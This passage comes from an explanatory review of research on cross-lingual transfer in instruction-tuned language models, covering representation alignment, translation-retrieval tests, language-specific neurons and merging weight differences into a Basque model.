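The method then trains the model to move Chinese sentences closer to their English translations in the shared part and further from them in the language-specific part, while keeping the English states in place. It uses 200 examples per language and changes only the last two of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. Bringing the languages together mainly improved the model's understanding of Chinese and hardly helped it write Chinese. Pushing them apart led to larger improvements in both understanding and writing.

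Training raised Llama 3's score for Chinese conversation from 2.72 to 5.77 out of 10, and the share of its replies in Chinese from 43.75% to 97.5%. Llama 3.1 already replied in Chinese 93.75% of the time before training, and its score rose only from 5.38 to 5.96. Much of Llama 3's gain therefore probably came from answering in the right language. The quality score for translation from English into Swahili hardly improved, from 71.4 to 71.9, so the method was much better at changing which language the model used than at teaching it a language it knew poorly.

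The experiment shows that a small change near the output was enough to bring out Chinese that Llama 3 already had. But Meta had already tuned both models, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model can do.

### Can the model match a sentence with its translation?

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used a retrieval test to measure the connection between languages. They ran 997 sentences in 35 languages through Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and averaged the internal states for each sentence at each layer. For a Swahili sentence, they looked for the closest match among the English ones. The score is the share of closest matches that were the correct translation.

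The middle layers did best in the retrieval test, but average accuracy was below 50%, and low-resource languages scored less than half the average. The researchers then tuned the models to pick out details such as the time and date in requests like "wake me up at five am this week". They trained on five languages and tested on others. Languages that had done better in the retrieval test before tuning also did better in this task afterwards.

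Tuning hardly changed the retrieval scores. Llama's average over 20 languages went from 39.1% to 39.4%, and Qwen's from 21.4% to 20.9%. This fits the idea that tuning uses an existing connection between languages without strengthening it. But as in *Lens*, the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so some of the connection may come from that earlier tuning.

To find out whether a stronger connection would improve transfer, Liu and Niehues alternated task training with training on pairs of translations. The second kind used the loss

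$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_s,h_t))}{\sum_v \exp(\text{sim}(h_s,h_v))}$$

where $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the middle-layer states for a sentence and its translation, $\text{sim}$ measures their similarity, and the sum runs over all the candidate translations in the training batch. The loss is low when the true translation is much closer than the others.

Llama's retrieval score rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but its F1 score in languages outside the task training rose only from 60.2 to 61.7. Qwen's F1 score rose by a similar amount, from 53.5 to 55.3, although its retrieval score didn't improve. The retrieval test may therefore predict transfer mainly because it reflects how well the model learned each language in pretraining. Models also fail to recall facts across languages more often than they fail to match whole sentences, so success at matching doesn't guarantee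 recall.

### Neurons for one language or many

A neuron in these models is a single unit whose output depends on the text the model is processing. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, counted how often each neuron was active in ten languages while a model processed answers to maths problems. With $p_k$ for the share of the time a neuron is active in language $k$, and $p'_k$ for the same values rescaled to add up to 1, they calculated

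$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

The first term is small if the neuron is active in only a few languages, and the second lowers the score of neurons that are very active in at least one language. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. From the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, the researchers separated those that were highly active in one language from those highly active in two to nine. They called neurons "general" if they were highly active in all ten languages.

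Language-specific neurons were most common in the early layers and near the output, while general neurons dominated the middle layers. Switching off a language's neurons mostly harmed the model's performance in that language, except in English, where it made almost no difference. English had far fewer language-specific neurons than the other languages, perhaps because the model uses its English neurons for every language.

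The researchers then trained the model, using only Chinese and German problems, to prefer solutions that closely matched its English ones. Average maths accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy also rose in languages not used in the training, from 56.8% to 69.2% in French and from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili. On average, Chinese and German each lost 37 single-language neurons and gained 232 shared ones. The other languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205.

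After training, 95.6% of the single-language neurons and 92.1% of those shared by several languages kept their roles, as would be expected if training mostly adjusts how the model uses existing parts. But a small change in the neurons can have a large effect on the answers, and the categories depend on thresholds that the researchers chose. The model had already learned to solve maths problems in all ten languages, so these results are weak evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant.

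### Adding the difference in weights

Tuning changes a base model's weights, and the change itself can serve as a test. Suppose one developer tunes a base model in English, while another continues pretraining the same base model on Basque text. Subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones leaves the change due to tuning, which someone can then add to the Basque model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Basque}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

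If the change mainly carries a format that all languages share, the new model should follow instructions in Basque without training on any Basque instructions. Ponce and Etchegoyhen cite two studies of this approach, *Chat Vector* (2024) by Huang, Li and colleagues and *DIPLomA* (2025) by Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi. Sainz and colleagues reversed the order by training Meta's already tuned model on Basque, and much of its English tuning carried over.

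Liu and Niehues also found that a model can combine separately trained changes. They trained one LoRA adapter on the task and another on matching translations, then merged them. The merged model scored 61.3 in languages outside the task training, compared with 60.2 with the task adapter alone and 61.7 when they trained both together.

Success with this method would be good evidence for the transfer prediction, but weaker evidence that tuning is superficial. The difference between two sets of weights contains everything that tuning changed, including any new facts or reasoning skills. For an 8-billion-weight model, it also has up to 8 billion numbers, so it is a much larger intervention than three examples in a prompt.
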